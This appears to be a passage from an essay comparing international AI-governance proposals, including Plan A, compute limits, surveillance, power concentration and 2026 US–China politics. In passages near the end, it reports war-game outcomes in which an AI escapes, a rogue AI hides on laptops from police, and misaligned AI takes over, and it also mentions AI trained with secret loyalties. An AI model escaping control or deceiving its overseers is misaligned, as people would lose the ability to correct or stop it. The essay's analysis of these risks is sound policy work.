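Davidson worries most about the third problem, which is that fear of retaliation would protect a state that cheats. Under nuclear deterrence, the same fear prevents a first attack. If America started a forbidden training run, China would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's, so it might do nothing. America would know this when deciding whether to cheat. China would also have to destroy factories and robots to stop America from quickly building new data centres, so carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

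The threat weakens as the AI industry grows. If Chinese leaders think a catastrophe would be fifty times as bad as losing their AI industry, they should strike when they put the chance of catastrophe above 2%. If the industry grows until a catastrophe is only ten times as bad, they should wait until the chance passes 10%. Kokotajlo counts the industry's growth as an advantage, because it gives both sides more reason every year to keep the deal. But it also gives them more reason to forgive a breach. In the earlier example, cheating was worthwhile when the chance of getting caught and punished was below 53%. If investigators catch 90% of cheats but governments punish only half of those, the chance is 45%, which is low enough to make cheating worthwhile.

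Davidson suggests handing the decision to very reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres without human approval when they detected a violation. That would make the threat believable, but a false alarm would be catastrophic, and no person would be there to catch it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that a Soviet warning system's report of five incoming American missiles was a malfunction.

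Kokotajlo replies that he wants destroying compute to be costly, because countries would threaten it over trade disputes if it were cheap. If it is ruinous, they will do it only to prevent something worse, and will settle smaller disputes by ordinary diplomacy. He accepts that there are intermediate cases. For example, a new president might announce that American researchers had found a safe path to superintelligence, and the rest of the world might be worried, but not enough to wreck its own economy. America would then go ahead while everyone else hoped for the best. He thinks this is still better than the present race, because people would have had several years to study AI and argue about the safety case.

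Whether that is enough depends on how well those governments judge the risk, since they would have no reason to destroy compute if they saw no danger. The AI Futures Project's own list of ways the deal could fail consists largely of people explaining away warnings, such as regulators who defer to companies and officials who approve a safety case because they want it to be true.

Davidson proposes instead to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If that deal broke down, companies would first have to build the extra chips, which takes years. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, but he prefers his own for several reasons. Governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget an algorithm. New methods are also more likely than larger models to break existing alignment techniques. And some safety techniques may need ten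 times as much compute, which would be available only if companies had been building it.

He and Davidson both sound unsure. Davidson's version has the advantage of being easier to change later. The world can hold back on chips and start building them once it has seen whether enforcement works, but it will be very reluctant to give up chips it has already built.

### How much watching

Enforcing any of these agreements gives somebody the power to watch and punish people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and an electric current. Among billions of people, a few would want to do it, and cities would not last long. He argued that such a world could survive only with policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong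 enough to stop any state. In his most extreme sketch, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials watch when software flags something suspicious. He offered this as something such a world might need, and recognized that tyrants could use it.

Advanced AI doesn't fit Bostrom's example as long as training it takes a data centre, because inspectors can visit a few thousand large sites without intruding on anyone's private life. Mowshowitz dismisses the complaint that enforcing ordinary export controls amounts to a global surveillance state, and he seems right about chips, since governments already track many dangerous goods. But better methods and cheaper chips would gradually let university departments, and eventually people with a good home computer, carry out dangerous training runs. Enforcing a compute limit on those runs would require surveillance something like Bostrom's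 tags.

Plan A keeps customers' conversations private, leaves laptops alone, and is meant to finish before home computers become dangerous. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander writes that completely stopping improvements in chips and algorithms might take measures that look authoritarian, which is one reason he wants the world to get what it needs from the deal within a couple of decades. Scher and colleagues exempt groups of up to sixteen chips, but they also want officials to watch researchers, and their halt has no end date. If it lasted for fifty years, its supporters might have to choose between much closer surveillance and letting the limit fail.

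### Countries without a vote

The United States and China would run most of these arrangements, and at first they would be the only members of Scher and colleagues' council. Alexander describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He calls including them a nice gesture, because no other country could do much with AI on its own.

That underestimates the other countries. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and by the AI Futures Project's own figures, countries other than the United States and China would have 45% of the compute by 2040. Kokotajlo puts more weight on these countries' consent than Alexander does. He expects Washington and Beijing to consult other governments from the start and to bring most major countries into a consortium within a year or two, though he admits that his team was vague about how much power each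 country would get.

Hosting data centres would give a few countries leverage. Mongolia, for example, could threaten to seize or destroy the American chips it hosted, which would give it much more influence than a seat at a yearly conference. But this leverage depends on geography and on the goodwill of America and China, and most countries would host nothing important. Even a rich region such as Europe could find the arrangement uncomfortable. If its data centres were split between places America could reach and places China could reach, neither power could stop a European breach without the other's help, and Europe might conspire with one of them.

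The Non-Proliferation Treaty caused resentment because it let five states keep nuclear weapons while its other members promised not to acquire them. India refused to sign, calling this division discriminatory. An AI agreement that let two countries decide when everyone else might have better medicine would invite the same complaint. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* goes furthest to avoid this by giving each country one vote at its conference, but that also gives the superpowers a reason to reject it.

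Plan A leaves much undecided even for the two leaders. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan covers at length how to make compute visible and let each side destroy the other's, but includes almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions. Kokotajlo left this out partly on purpose, because he expects constant bargaining and has no strong opinion about the concessions. But bargaining tends to favour the strong, so a small country would be safer with a written rule.

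### Rule by whoever holds the licences

An authority that decides who may build AI becomes more powerful as AI does. If it also controlled the most capable systems, it might never be possible to remove. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments have usually depended on having no better example in view, and that a single world government would remove the free and prosperous neighbours with which people compare their own country. An AI authority could have some of the same effect just by preventing anyone else from catching up, even if it didn't govern the whole world.

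Miotti's MAGIC, the single international laboratory allowed above the compute limit, is the design most exposed to the concentration of power, because the same institution builds the most capable AI and shuts down its competitors. The proposed safeguard is that many countries would run it together. This would work as long as the countries didn't all want the same thing and didn't fall under the influence of one member.

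Plan A tries to avoid any such institution. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect people to keep control of superintelligent AI if the present race continues. Even if the companies somehow aligned it, the group thinks one person or a handful would control the only army of superintelligences for some months and have various ways to take over the world. A slower pace would let dozens of companies in several countries reach the same level, and published research would make it hard for a chief executive or a president to train AI with secret loyalties. Kokotajlo is frustrated that critics accuse the plan of creating a global regulator, since each country would regulate its own companies. He also suggests that in America a congressional committee or the Supreme Court should oversee how the president uses these powers.

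His own war games show that this isn't foolproof. In one, researchers had successfully aligned AI, but the American president made himself dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world. Other countries and many Americans resisted, apparently without much success. The game is little evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that two governments able to check each other can also collude.

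A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that AI companies would still be private by then. The commenter argues that if voters already disliked these companies and a president believed superintelligence was coming, nationalising them would be simpler and more popular than negotiating with China, and notes that the government has legal powers it could use. Nationalisation would remove much of the competition that Plan A relies on. Research transparency might survive, but a government that had just taken over its AI industry would be tempted to classify everything.

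Kokotajlo concedes that a complete halt might be better than Plan A at preventing AI dictatorship, since nobody would have the superhuman systems that make it possible. The two members of the halt's council would still have a great deal of power over other countries. But they would govern with roughly today's AI, and a government that wanted to get rid of them would have a better chance.

### The politics of 2026

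By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were talking about slower development more openly than governments were. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and finally cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and the Indian news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it. Outside evaluators could make a later limit easier to enforce, but they don't limit anything yet. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

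President Trump doesn't want to slow AI down either. By mid-September he had rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. The Associated Press also reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

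A few days earlier, after Trump met Xi, the American government had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. None of this restricts what either country may build. In Scher and colleagues' six-stage path to a halt, sharing some information is only part of the first stage.

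China's top diplomat said in the summer that Beijing was speeding up the creation of its own global organisation for AI cooperation, according to Semafor's report on Plan A. Such a body might give poorer countries more say than a bilateral deal would, but Washington is unlikely to let an organisation founded by China inspect American data centres.

American voters are more cautious about AI than their president. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence also found caution. But nobody knows how many of the people who tell pollsters that companies should be careful would accept Chinese inspectors in Virginia, or building America's data centres in Mongolia. Kokotajlo, who has been thinking about advanced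 AI for over a decade, doesn't trust predictions about what will move the public. Almost everyone he knew expected jobs to be the main issue, and he doubts that anyone foresaw the arguments about how much water data centres use.

Plan A's writers see a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it, according to 80,000 Hours. The range is rough, as Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate by the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare. The writers told Axios they know that conditions are bad, with Congress gridlocked and tension with China, but think it is still worth recommending what would be good.

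Their main reason for hope is that governments sometimes change their minds very fast. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering Anthropic to stop deploying a version of Claude, out of concern that users could get around its safeguards. The Soviet Union became an ally of Britain, and soon of the United States, when Hitler invaded it in 1941.

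The team has also run about a hundred war games, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. In most games that begin with an ordinary race, the players keep racing. In many, the United States and China suddenly agree to shut down their data centres, usually after an AI has escaped, and usually too late. Three or four games ended with most of the world's data centres off, a small covert project running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI moving between people's laptops to avoid the police.

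About ten games began with both governments already wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of them, though, the players limited compute without making research public. They learned little about alignment over several years, then a new administration lifted the limit, and misaligned AI took over. The players were people imagining how governments would behave, so the proportions are weak evidence of what real governments would do. But the games that went better started from the political agreement that Plan A considers unlikely.
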